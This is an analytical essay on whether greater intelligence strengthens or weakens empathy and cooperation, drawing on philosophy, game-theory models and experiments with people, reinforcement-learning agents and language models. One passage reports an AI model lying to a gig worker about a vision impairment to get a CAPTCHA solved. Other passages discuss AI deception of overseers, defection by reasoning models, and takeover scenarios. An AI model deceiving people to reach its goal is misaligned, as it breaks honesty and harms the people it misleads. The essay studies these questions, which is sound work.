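# Intelligence, Empathy and Cooperation: Whether Greater Intelligence Strengthens or Weakens Prosocial Values

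## The competing claims and the terms they use

Moral philosophers have long asked whether greater intelligence makes agents kinder or merely more effective, and economists, psychologists and AI researchers now study the question through experiments and simulations. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Intelligence might strengthen an agent's motive to benefit others, or weaken it. It might also leave the agent's motives unchanged but make their effects larger, whether good or bad. A fourth possibility, called the balance thesis, is that intelligence does good only alongside enough empathy, so that a society thrives only if the two are in the right proportion.

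### What the words mean

Intelligence, or capability, is how well an agent predicts, plans and learns in pursuit of its goals, whatever those goals are. Ron Rolheiser, a Catholic priest and writer, describes wisdom as intelligence informed by empathy, but defining intelligence itself that way would settle the question before any cases were examined. Researchers do not measure intelligence in the full sense and instead use proxies. For people, they often use a score on Raven's progressive matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. For language models, they often use whether the developer built the model to reason at length before it answers. A result about one proxy does not carry over to the other without further argument.

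Prosocial values are lasting motives to benefit others. Ibanez, Matallana and Miller (2023), in *Can prosocial values improve brain health?*, use the term more broadly to cover beliefs, attitudes and behaviours. This makes it hard to identify people who help others only for their own benefit. Limiting the term to motives avoids this problem.

"Empathy" is a more confusing term. Ibanez and colleagues describe it as the ability to understand and share the feelings of others, which combines two things that can occur separately. Perspective-taking, which psychologists often call cognitive empathy, is working out what another agent sees, believes or wants. Concern for others, often called affective empathy, is caring about another's welfare for its own sake. A skilled swindler on the phone to a widower can tell that he is lonely, trusts his bank, and would be ashamed to ask his daughter for advice.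 The swindler uses this accurate perspective-taking to empty the widower's account.

An AI model did something similar in a test recounted in an excerpt from Robert Wright's *The God Test* in Fortune (2026). It tried to get a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. To lie that well, the model had to predict that the worker would probably not help if told the truth.

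The same ambiguity confuses public argument. Prospect reviewed Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* together with *The Empathy Instinct*, in whose subtitle Peter Bazalgette promises a more civil society. The books are less opposed than their titles suggest. Bloom, a psychologist, objects to feeling what others feel as a guide to action, but he argues in his subtitle for "rational compassion", which is a kind of concern. Formal models avoid the problem by reducing concern to one number, the concern weight α, which is how much an agent counts another's payoff relative to its own. A selfish agent has an α of 0, and one that counts both payoffs equally has an α of 1.

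### Who holds what

The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Why societies cooperate*, call intelligence "the primary condition for a socially cohesive, cooperative society". They tested this claim against two rival explanations, a good heart and good norms. Volunteers repeatedly played a game in which cheating a partner brings a gain now but can lead to a larger loss later. The economists grouped them by matrices score, by agreeableness (a personality trait that covers trust and generosity) or by conscientiousness. The group with high matrices scores reached almost full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the low-scoring group. Agreeable and disagreeable groups did not clearly differ, and the conscientious learned to cooperate more slowly. Proto and colleagues propose that intelligence works through insightful self-interest, meaning that people smart enough to foresee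 the consequences of cheating stop doing it. This explanation does not require more intelligent players to care more about others.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, has suggested how intelligence could change what an agent cares about. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that human empathy for animals probably emerges because people model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, which is the efficient way to do it. If so, an AI that models other minds well might come to care about them too. Sutskever gave this as a reason why an AI that cares about sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans. He did not say that this care would develop on its own, and he called it mysterious how evolution gave people their social desires.

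*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more sweeping version of the claim. It argues that complex adaptive systems settle into cooperation, as cells do in a body, and that selfish optimisation is the exception, as cancer is. It adds that an AI descended from language models would inherit human values from the text it learned from. The biological argument is weak as it stands. A body's cells share nearly all their genes and reproduce through a common germ line, so their cooperation is little evidence of how agents with diverging interests would behave. The argument from training data is more serious, though the essay concedes the standard reply that a system able to model its overseers can also deceive them.

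Jean-Jacques Rousseau held nearly the reverse in his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). Pity, he wrote, comes before any reflection, and even animals show signs of it. Horses, for example, dislike stepping on a living body. Pity is strongest when the onlooker identifies closely with the sufferer. Reason weakens that identification, he argued, because it produces *amour propre*, a self-love that turns a person inward, and reflection strengthens this self-love. Rousseau's claim is about values, and he supports it with conjecture about a state of nature that nobody has observed.

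Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked models to share or keep an endowment. OpenAI's GPT-4o shared in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, which reasons before answering, shared in 20. Groups with more reasoning models also earned less over repeated rounds. The forum essay lists evidence that defection rises with intelligence in artificial systems as one of the things that would change its author's mind. Whether this result qualifies depends on how well explicit reasoning serves as a proxy for intelligence. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, conclude more cautiously from similar experiments that greater capability does not naturally produce cooperation.

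Immanuel Kant argues in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that the effect of intelligence depends on the will that uses it. He considers intelligence, wit and judgement desirable in many respects, but says they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" when the will behind them is bad. He says the same of self-control, because coolness makes a villain far more dangerous. On this view, greater intelligence makes an agent's effects larger but does not determine whether they are good or bad. The orthogonality thesis in AI safety is the similar claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

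Many claims resemble the balance thesis, but a short search found no developed statement of it outside fiction. The plainest version is in the blurb of kbbailey's story *The Empathy Threshold*, in which a scientist's simulation demonstrates that human prosperity stems from a balance of empathy and intelligence. The Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, in a teaching that 84000's *Wisdom Without Compassion?* summarises, likens wisdom and compassion to the two wings of a bird, but he is describing one person's spiritual progress. Rolheiser writes about society, complaining that our compassion lags well behind our brilliance, but he doesn't say what would follow if compassion caught up.

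Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, comes closest to this position among prominent figures, though his subject is AI. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling a New York audience that "Everybody's going for more intelligence," while hardly anyone works on making the new beings care about us. He repeated the point in October, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026). Hinton asks for more care, but he doesn't specify a proportion between care and intelligence, and nothing in his argument implies that an AI could care too much for its level of ability.

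A full-strength balance thesis would have to go further and claim, roughly, that a society needs more concern as its intelligence rises, and that adding either without the other eventually leaves people worse off. On this view, intelligence increases agents' ability both to help and to harm one another. If they have too little concern, part of every gain in ability goes into new forms of exploitation, which arise faster than anyone can prevent them. People who are concerned for others but lack ability give help that doesn't work and fail to notice the cheats who live off it.

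That last clause makes the thesis distinctive. Almost anyone would grant that intelligence and empathy are both useful, but if more of either always improved a society, it would not need to balance them. The thesis requires cases in which more intelligence at a fixed level of concern, or more concern at a fixed level of intelligence, lowers welfare, meaning the total or average payoff of everyone in the society. "Balance" also has several precise meanings, which do not all lead to the same predictions.

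### Values, behaviour and lasting cooperation

These claims are hard to compare because they conflate what an agent values, what it does, and whether cooperation in its group lasts. In Kant's classic example of the difference between values and behaviour, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. Because his own advantage requires this honesty, it is no evidence that he cares about his customers.

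Sutskever's claim and Li and Shirado's finding could both be right, because his is about what an agent comes to care about and theirs is based on counting choices in games. Rousseau could also be right if reflection weakens pity while people cooperate more each century because they have learned that it benefits them. Whether language models have values at all is disputed. Lichtenberg reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Hinton that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings. Experiments on these models give direct evidence about behaviour but at most indirect evidence about values.

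Lasting cooperation is a property of the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that in public goods experiments with people, contributions tend to start fairly high and then decline over repeated rounds. It is more plausible that some players saw others holding back and stopped paying for them than that the players became worse people within an hour.

Another forum essay, *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, applies the point to an extreme case, a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, free of greed and malice, that share a finite supply of computing power. One of them gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to acquire more and more. It can foresee that cornering the supply will end in collapse, but it carries on because it can also foresee that the others will suffer first. The essay proposes that the others impose a rule limiting whoever is ahead.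 This is a neat argument against relying on intelligence, but it is a weaker argument than it looks against relying on good values, because the essay removes malice from its minds without giving them concern for one another. Each wants only to keep existing and improving, which makes α zero, or close to it. The essay leaves open what equally brilliant minds with some regard for one another would do.

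### Two games

Most of the evidence comes from social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. To cooperate is to bear a cost that brings others a larger benefit; to defect is to decline. The smallest example is the donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. With b = 4 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are these:

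| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | 3 | −1 |
| Player does not help | 4 | 0 |

If the partner helps, helping yields 3 and declining yields 4. If the partner declines, helping yields −1 and declining yields 0. Either way, declining leaves a player better off by 1, the amount a helper gives up, and with only one round the partner cannot respond later. Two selfish players who reason correctly therefore end with 0 each, although each could have had 3. Better reasoning would not change this result, because neither has made a mistake. A different result would require a change in the players' concern for each other, the number of rounds, or the rules.

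The public goods game extends the dilemma to n players. Each decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool, a multiplier k enlarges the pool, and all the players share it equally. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven players, k = 1.6 and 20 tokens each. With everyone in one pool, a player who contributes x tokens receives

(20 − x) + 1.6 × (total contributions) ÷ 7.

Each token a player contributes returns 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, to that player, a net loss of about 0.77. The other six players receive about 1.37 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32 tokens; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. (The paper's totals are 52 and 40 because they include another 20 tokens that players could spend on rewarding or punishing one another.) A player does best by contributing nothing while the other six contribute everything, ending with about 47 tokens to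 their 27 each. A player who contributes everything while the other six contribute nothing ends with fewer than 5.

Free-riding is also harder to punish in the larger game. In a repeated donation game, a player can respond to a partner's refusal by refusing in turn, which punishes only that partner. But a player who stops contributing to a common pool hurts the loyal contributors as well as the free-rider.

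### Three kinds of model

Researchers run these games with people and in agent-based models, which simulate many agents that follow rules or learn, so that researchers can observe the collective result. Three kinds of model matter most for this question, and they differ in where an agent's behaviour comes from.

In an evolutionary model, each agent carries a strategy, such as "always help" or "help those who helped last time". Agents play, and strategies that earn more leave more copies in the next generation, with occasional random mutations. The mix of strategies can therefore change without any agent reasoning about what to do. In the donation game above, with random partners and a share p of unconditional helpers, a helper earns 4p − 1 on average and a non-helper earns 4p. Non-helpers always earn one point more, so the share of helpers shrinks over the generations and the average payoff,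 3p, falls towards zero. Modellers then add something, such as memory, reputation or neighbours who meet repeatedly, and see whether helpers survive. These models usually represent intelligence as what a strategy can do, such as how many past rounds it can take into account.

In a reinforcement-learning model, each agent changes its own behaviour as it learns. It starts with no useful strategy, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought more. Over many thousands of rounds this can produce complex behaviour that nobody programmed. When several agents learn at once, a strategy that worked earlier may stop working because the others have adapted. The researcher sets the agent's values by defining its reward. For example, adding a fraction of a partner's payoff to the agent's own reward builds in concern for the partner. The researcher can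 vary capability separately, through the size of the agent's network, the length of its memory or the weight it puts on future rewards.

A language-model simulation starts from agents that already have dispositions. The researcher describes the game in words to a large language model trained on human writing, asks for a decision, and reports the outcome in the next prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran 15 rounds this way. Each agent saw the rules, its own last five rounds and anonymous data about the other players, and had to give a reason for each choice. The prompts suggested no goal. The tokens earned in such a game typically do not determine which agents reproduce and are not used to train the model, so whatever the model pursues came from its earlier training. The researcher has to infer it from the choices and the stated reasons. Unlike the other kinds of model, a language model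 may also have been trained on the scholarly literature about the game it is playing. To guard against this, Li and Shirado did not tell the models in their repeated games how many rounds there would be, or even that the game would repeat. They said only that future interactions were uncertain.

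## Whether understanding others leads to caring about them

In a reinforcement-learning model, a researcher can make an agent more capable without changing what it values. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that capability and values would stay separate in a very intelligent mind. They argue that such a mind would discover moral truths and act on them, or would come to care about more and more beings through reasoning. Others argue that a mind understands other minds by simulating them, and that simulating someone in pain leads to sympathy.

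### The orthogonality thesis

The main opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. Bostrom too defines intelligence as skill in pursuing goals, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long.

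Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on this definition of intelligence. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but the man could still be a superb planner. Someone who thinks a fully rational agent must care about the right things can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis, because it concerns planning ability and not rationality in that sense.

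The thesis also claims only that a combination is possible, not that every combination is equally likely. A person can be tall and light or short and heavy, yet height still predicts weight. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes AI safety advocates for moving from this claim to the claim that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. If that were true, a superintelligence would be benevolent only by luck, since few possible goals leave room for human beings. In a small poll it reports, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility.

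Imagined AIs that count grains of sand are evidence only about what is possible. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* also addresses only possibility, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost arbitrary goals could exist and that people able to build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals. Intelligence and benevolence might still go together in practice. The forum essay suggests, for example, that this could happen because nearly all developers will want AI that people can live with, or because nobody can model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. Bostrom predicts a less comforting correlation, because he thinks an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

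### Moral truths and the motive to act on them

The moral-knowledge argument is an attempt to show that a superintelligence could not have bad goals. It has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true.
2. Reasoning can discover which ones.
3. A superintelligence reasons better than any human, so it would discover them.
4. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.

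Together, these premises imply that a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally. Philosophers call the first premise moral realism and the last one moral internalism. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, takes the argument seriously because its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to reject internalism.

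Even if all four premises are true, it is hard to say what an AI that found the correct moral code would do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that neither philosophers nor the public agree on what that code is.

The fourth premise is the disputed step. The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives friends sound moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists reply that the professor isn't really making moral judgements and is only using the word "ought" as other people use it. Dung observes that this is a rule about what to call a judgement, and that such a person could exist whichever label we use. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and the internalist could conclude only that it had not sincerely judged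 killing to be wrong.

I see no way for the argument's defenders to avoid a problem with the word "judging". If it means only reaching the right answer, the fourth premise is doubtful, and if it includes being moved by the answer, intelligence no longer guarantees that a superintelligence would judge at all.

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest claim. He suggests, partly from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common basis. If so, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon add that people can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung replies that an agent can have this ability but no reason to use it. For example, a footballer who wants their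 team to win would be unwise to change that goal, because they might end up playing for the other side.

People do change their goals, but Dung answers that they never give up basic drives such as breathing and eating, and that an AI's final goal may be more like one of those. This comparison is less convincing than the football team, because people sometimes do abandon the goals that matter here, such as national glory or cheap meat, after thinking about them. Dung's other answer is that AI systems may differ from people. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because circling earned points. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

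### The widening circle

Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning widens a concern for others that evolution had largely confined to relatives and neighbours. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they look for reasons that everyone in the group could accept. Once they grant that their own interests count no more than a neighbour's, they struggle to explain why the interests of those outside their village, nation or species should count for less.

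Singer's argument assumes agents who already care about someone else or need to justify themselves. An agent that cares about no one else can prefer its own welfare without contradicting itself, and a powerful enough agent does not need to justify its actions. The argument could therefore explain how agents come to care about more individuals without explaining how they come to care about others at all.

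The historical evidence is similarly limited because it does not isolate the effect of intelligence. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes attempts to extrapolate from the observation that people became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually. It responds with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. That thesis is about what is possible, so it cannot refute a trend. A better objection is that trade, courts and wealth also grew, and they can make selfish people behave better.

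Dung's summary of the debate mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But many of the scientists who left Germany, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and had urgent reasons unrelated to their intelligence to oppose the regime.

### Kindness that pays

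An intelligent agent might also become benevolent because benevolence is useful. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider this possibility along with two ways the agent's motives might change more deeply. They conclude that none of the three is likely to make a highly intelligent AI benevolent unless its designers deliberately arrange for it.

The simplest route from understanding others to treating them well is self-interest, as with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. This works among agents of roughly equal power, who can reward and punish one another, but an AI far more capable than humans might have little to fear or gain from them.

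An agent could instead acquire a lasting benevolent disposition. Bostrom describes how this might benefit an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it. The agent might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it had done so. This is one of the few cases in which an agent has a selfish reason to change what it ultimately wants, and it requires that others can inspect the agent's goals and that the agent needs their trust.

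Finally, an agent might come to value human welfare for its own sake, as people sometimes do after first being kind for the rewards. But an agent that foresees this change will usually expect it to interfere with its present goals, and so has a reason to prevent it, as Dung illustrates with football. This argument is weaker for agents that do not foresee the change or cannot control their own learning, which includes most people.

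In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon reports that Joshua Fox used horses to illustrate the limits of self-interested kindness. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is growing. That growth supports Singer's view more than it undermines Fox's, because people who campaign for horses neither fear them nor expect anything in return. Cannon also doubts that a system is superintelligent if it destroys the conditions for achieving its own goal. But an AI built to make paperclips needs metal and energy, and it could preserve both without preserving people.

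### Simulation and sympathy

According to the simulation argument, intelligence can produce concern more directly. Sutskever suggested that people model others with the circuit they use to model themselves. *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, adds that simulating someone this way activates some of the same feelings. If those feelings lead to helping, better understanding should bring more concern.

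The philosopher David Pearce takes this idea furthest in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019). He imagines a superintelligence with a far stronger form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. It would feel everyone's pain as its own and could not casually hurt anyone. Pearce considers failure to grasp another's point of view an intellectual failure, because that point of view is part of the world. On his account, a clever sociopath who knows that his victims suffer has an incomplete picture of their suffering.

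Pearce's conclusion follows partly from his definition, because he calls a mind "full-spectrum" only if it can represent experience in this way. He accepts that an AI without feelings could remake the world with no insight into what it was doing, and one of his defenders concedes in the comments that such an AI could take over. Pearce also expects that if ordinary people could read one another's thoughts, most relationships would end in bitterness. Someone who shares another person's pain can sometimes relieve their own distress more easily by looking away than by helping.

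Another commenter, G Gordon Worley III, identifies the disputed step as Pearce's assumption that a superintelligence would model others with the machinery it uses to model itself. Predicting something doesn't require resembling it, so an AI might predict grief without feeling any.

Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that people constantly simulate one another to coordinate, even when buying groceries. On this view, to also care about someone, they need only one more mechanism, which makes it rewarding to imagine that person getting what they want. Sotala infers that an AI able to follow human instructions well would already have most of what kindness requires, and that adding the rest might be fairly easy.

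Sotala's own example shows that predicting what someone wants doesn't require caring about them. To avoid punishment, a servant carrying a table with a despot has to predict what the despot wants, even if the servant hates him. One commenter objects that adding the component that makes the predictor care is the hard part, since an advanced AI would also understand the concept of "not killing everyone" and would likewise need only an extra component to care about it. Sotala answers that preference fulfilment may be simpler and more natural to learn than a specific concept like that, but he admits that he doesn't know which design and reward would produce it. He also notes that language models simulate people fairly well with an architecture unlike a brain, and that some autistic people learn to understand others through explicit models. Both examples suggest that modelling others accurately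 does not require reusing one's own feelings.

Sotala's missing piece might appear by accident if an agent that learns to predict its own rewards represents "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" so similarly that it treats both as bad. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he attributes compassion to innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which work roughly as a reward function does in reinforcement learning. On his view, people evolved to have the missing piece, and an AI would not get it merely by learning about people.

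### Hungry agents

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested whether seeing another's need is enough to produce help. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained simulated agents whose energy runs down unless they eat. Each agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from a healthy level, and its reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next. Some agents could observe their partner's energy. Others could not, but had their own drive coupled to the partner's:

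D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

The 0.5 does the job of the concern weight α. A further group had both observation and coupling, and a comparison group had neither.

The first of three environments imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner who can do nothing. Each agent's energy is high or low, and at each step high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps. In the second environment, the possessor has to carry food along a row of five positions to reach a trapped partner. In the third, both agents move around a field, and either can become too weak or injured to move and then depend on the other for food.

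In all three, agents learned to help only when they had coupling. Perspective-taking did not create concern, since possessors that merely observed their partner did no better than those that ignored it. It did make concern more efficient. In the mesh environment, a possessor with coupling alone passed food often and indiscriminately, while one that also observed its partner passed food more selectively, when the partner was low.

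A later experiment comes closer to the simulation argument. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, hid the partner's energy and gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to decode its own expressions and then applied the same decoder to its partner's, so it read the partner through a model of itself. These are the average numbers of steps for which both agents survived in the five-position environment, over 20 runs per condition:

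| Possessor's observation | Decoder | Not coupled | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the partner | Trained | – | 2,147 |
| Partner's expression | Trained | 356 | 2,625 |
| Partner's decoded energy | Trained | 342 | 2,812 |
| Nothing about the partner | Untrained | – | 1,628 |
| Partner's expression | Untrained | 368 | 1,125 |
| Partner's decoded energy | Untrained | 295 | 1,182 |

A partner that started at the healthy level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors probably gave almost no help. Coupling through an untrained decoder, which guesses the partner's energy poorly, still led to longer survival on average than accurate reading without coupling. But those results varied widely, and Yoshida and Man did not expect them and cannot yet explain them.

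The experiment is strong evidence that information about another's need does not by itself motivate help. It is weaker evidence about whether understanding tends to produce concern in other kinds of mind, because the reward rules made that unlikely here. Yoshida and Man show before any training that eating is always best for a selfish possessor in the mesh environment. The partner's death also ends the run for the possessor, but the reward includes nothing for staying alive, so this gives the possessor no reason to share.

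Agents in the field had a better selfish reason to help, since each might later need rescuing. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents gave a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. More patient agents might have learned to rescue each other without any coupling, though that would have been helpful behaviour rather than concern.

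### Minds built differently

The experiment also does not rule out the accidental sympathy that Byrnes disputes. Yoshida and Man computed each reward directly from the energy levels, so an agent had no learned sense of what was bad for itself that could spill over to its partner. The decoder supplied information about the partner but did not generate the possessor's own hunger. A fairer test would use the same learned system for the agent's own hunger and its partner's, then check whether any concern for the partner survived further training. That training would tend to remove the concern if helping reduced the agent's reward.

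People seem able to learn from experience to link another person's happiness with their own. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports an experiment in which participants began to care more about someone after that person's joy had become linked to a reward for themselves. The effect was subtle, but it lasted after the rewards stopped. The psychologist Leor Hackel compares it to Pavlov's dogs learning to salivate at a bell. Self-interest produced something like concern in this experiment, but the participants already had whatever social drives humans have evolved.

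Language models are different because they could have picked up patterns of concern from human writing without anyone adding a coupling term. Byrnes nevertheless predicts in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that superintelligence will be callously indifferent unless researchers invent new techniques. A commenter on the post replies that systems built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as they become superintelligent, but adds that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, so evidence from older models may not apply for long.

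## How much empathy cooperation needs in formal models

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents learned to feed a partner when their reward counted the partner's hunger at half the weight of their own. The researchers chose that weight, and a smaller one might have been enough. In simple games, basic algebra gives the smallest weight that makes agents cooperate. It is harder to tell whether agents with that much concern for others would survive in competition with agents that have none, and what perspective-taking adds.

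### The smallest weight that produces help

Suppose an agent tries to maximise its own payoff plus α times its partner's. In the donation game, helping costs the agent c and gives the partner b, so it changes the agent's total by

αb − c.

The agent helps if αb − c is above zero, where b is the partner's gain, c is what the agent gives up, and α is the weight the agent puts on the partner's gains relative to its own. This means that α must exceed c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25, so an agent that counts a partner's gains at more than a quarter of its own will help even in a single round and with nothing in return. The formula does not include foresight or skill at reading the partner. The agent needs only enough intelligence to know how much it gives up and how much the partner gains.

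In the public goods game, each token an agent contributes returns k/n tokens to it, a loss of 1 − k/n. Each of the other n − 1 players also receives k/n. If the agent counts each of their payoffs at α, one token changes its total by

α(n − 1)k/n − (1 − k/n).

This is above zero when

α > (n − k) / (k(n − 1)).

For seven players and k = 1.6, the threshold is 5.4/9.6, or 0.5625. An agent with α = 0.4 would therefore help its partner in the donation game but put nothing into the common pool.

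The level of concern needed for cooperation rises with group size, but only up to a limit. With k still at 1.6, the threshold is 0.25 for two players and 0.5625 for seven, and it never passes 0.625. Each token returns less to the contributor in a larger group, but it also benefits more people the contributor cares about. This assumes that the contributor cares equally about every other member, however large the group.

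Cooperation changes abruptly at these thresholds because the value of helping does not depend on what others do or on how much the agent has already given. If one token is worth contributing, so are all 20. When everyone has the same α, raising it from 0.24 to 0.26 moves the donation game from nobody helping to everybody helping, and the average payoff rises from 0 to 3. Raising α from 0.26 to 1 changes nothing. A real population would change more gradually, because people differ in how much they care and a small increase would change the behavior only of those near the threshold. Mistakes would make the change even more gradual.

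### Caring about a partner who may not care back

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents that make such mistakes and also try to predict their partners. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring preferred outcomes and reduce their uncertainty. The agents in this model score each action by

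(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff,

and usually choose the action with the higher score. The weight λ is the concern weight on a different scale, with α = λ/(1 − λ). A selfish agent has a λ of 0, and one with equal regard has a λ of 0.5. At λ = 1 an agent ignores its own payoff entirely.

Pairs of agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other 0. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its concern for its partner, λ, equals (p + 1)/5. This threshold is 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect and 0.4 if the partner is sure to cooperate. It is lower with a defector because cooperating loses the agent 1 point instead of 2 and gains the partner 4 points instead of 3.

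When both partners had the same λ, they both cooperated in these shares of rounds:

| λ of both agents | Equivalent α | Without learning about the partner | With learning about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The rise is steep but not a step, because the agents choose the better action only most of the time. As they choose it more reliably, the curve approaches a step. In the version without learning, that step is at a λ of about 0.42.

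Albarracin and colleagues report two sets of runs with unequal partners, and the results differ. Both sets paired an agent with a strongly caring partner, whose λ was 0.7, and varied the agent's own λ. In one set, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation rose past half as the agent's λ went from 0.20 to 0.25. In the other, the share was about 2% at 0.2 and reached half only at around 0.4. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the agents may have had different expectations in the two sets, since the formula puts the boundary at 0.2 for an agent that expects defection and at 0.4 for one that expects cooperation.

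Cooperation fails completely when the gap in empathy is wide enough. An agent with λ = 0.6 cooperated in every round with a selfish partner that always defected, earning 0 points per round while the partner earned 5. In a separate test against a partner programmed always to defect, a λ = 0.6 agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated. Its λ was fixed, so what it learned about the partner could not reduce its empathy.

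Exploitation of this kind is unfair, but it earns the pair 5 points a round in total, compared with 2 when both defect. This is a problem for the balance thesis, which needs cases where more concern leaves a society worse off. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) finds more generally that, when all members of a group are equally altruistic, more altruism can lower the group's total payoff only if the equilibrium is unstable. A supporter of the balance thesis would do better to look at groups whose members have unequal concern, and at what happens when the exploiters multiply.

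The same model separates understanding a partner from caring about it. Two selfish agents never both cooperated in the same round, whether or not they learned about each other. Two agents that learned and had a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that sophisticated social modelling is "motivationally underdetermined", meaning that it can serve cooperation or manipulation depending on whether the agent values its partner's welfare.

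The comparison illustrates this point more than it tests it. These agents considered only the current round, in which defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so no prediction could have led a selfish agent to cooperate. But among agents that already cared somewhat, at λ = 0.4, learning nearly doubled mutual cooperation between equals, though part of the increase may have come from a bonus the learning agents received for actions likely to reveal how much the partner cared.

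Planning further ahead could increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the partner. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's previous move, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when they considered one round and in 95% when they considered two. With partners that responded only weakly to past moves, longer planning slightly reduced cooperation near the threshold. Albarracin and colleagues therefore call planning depth "motivationally neutral".

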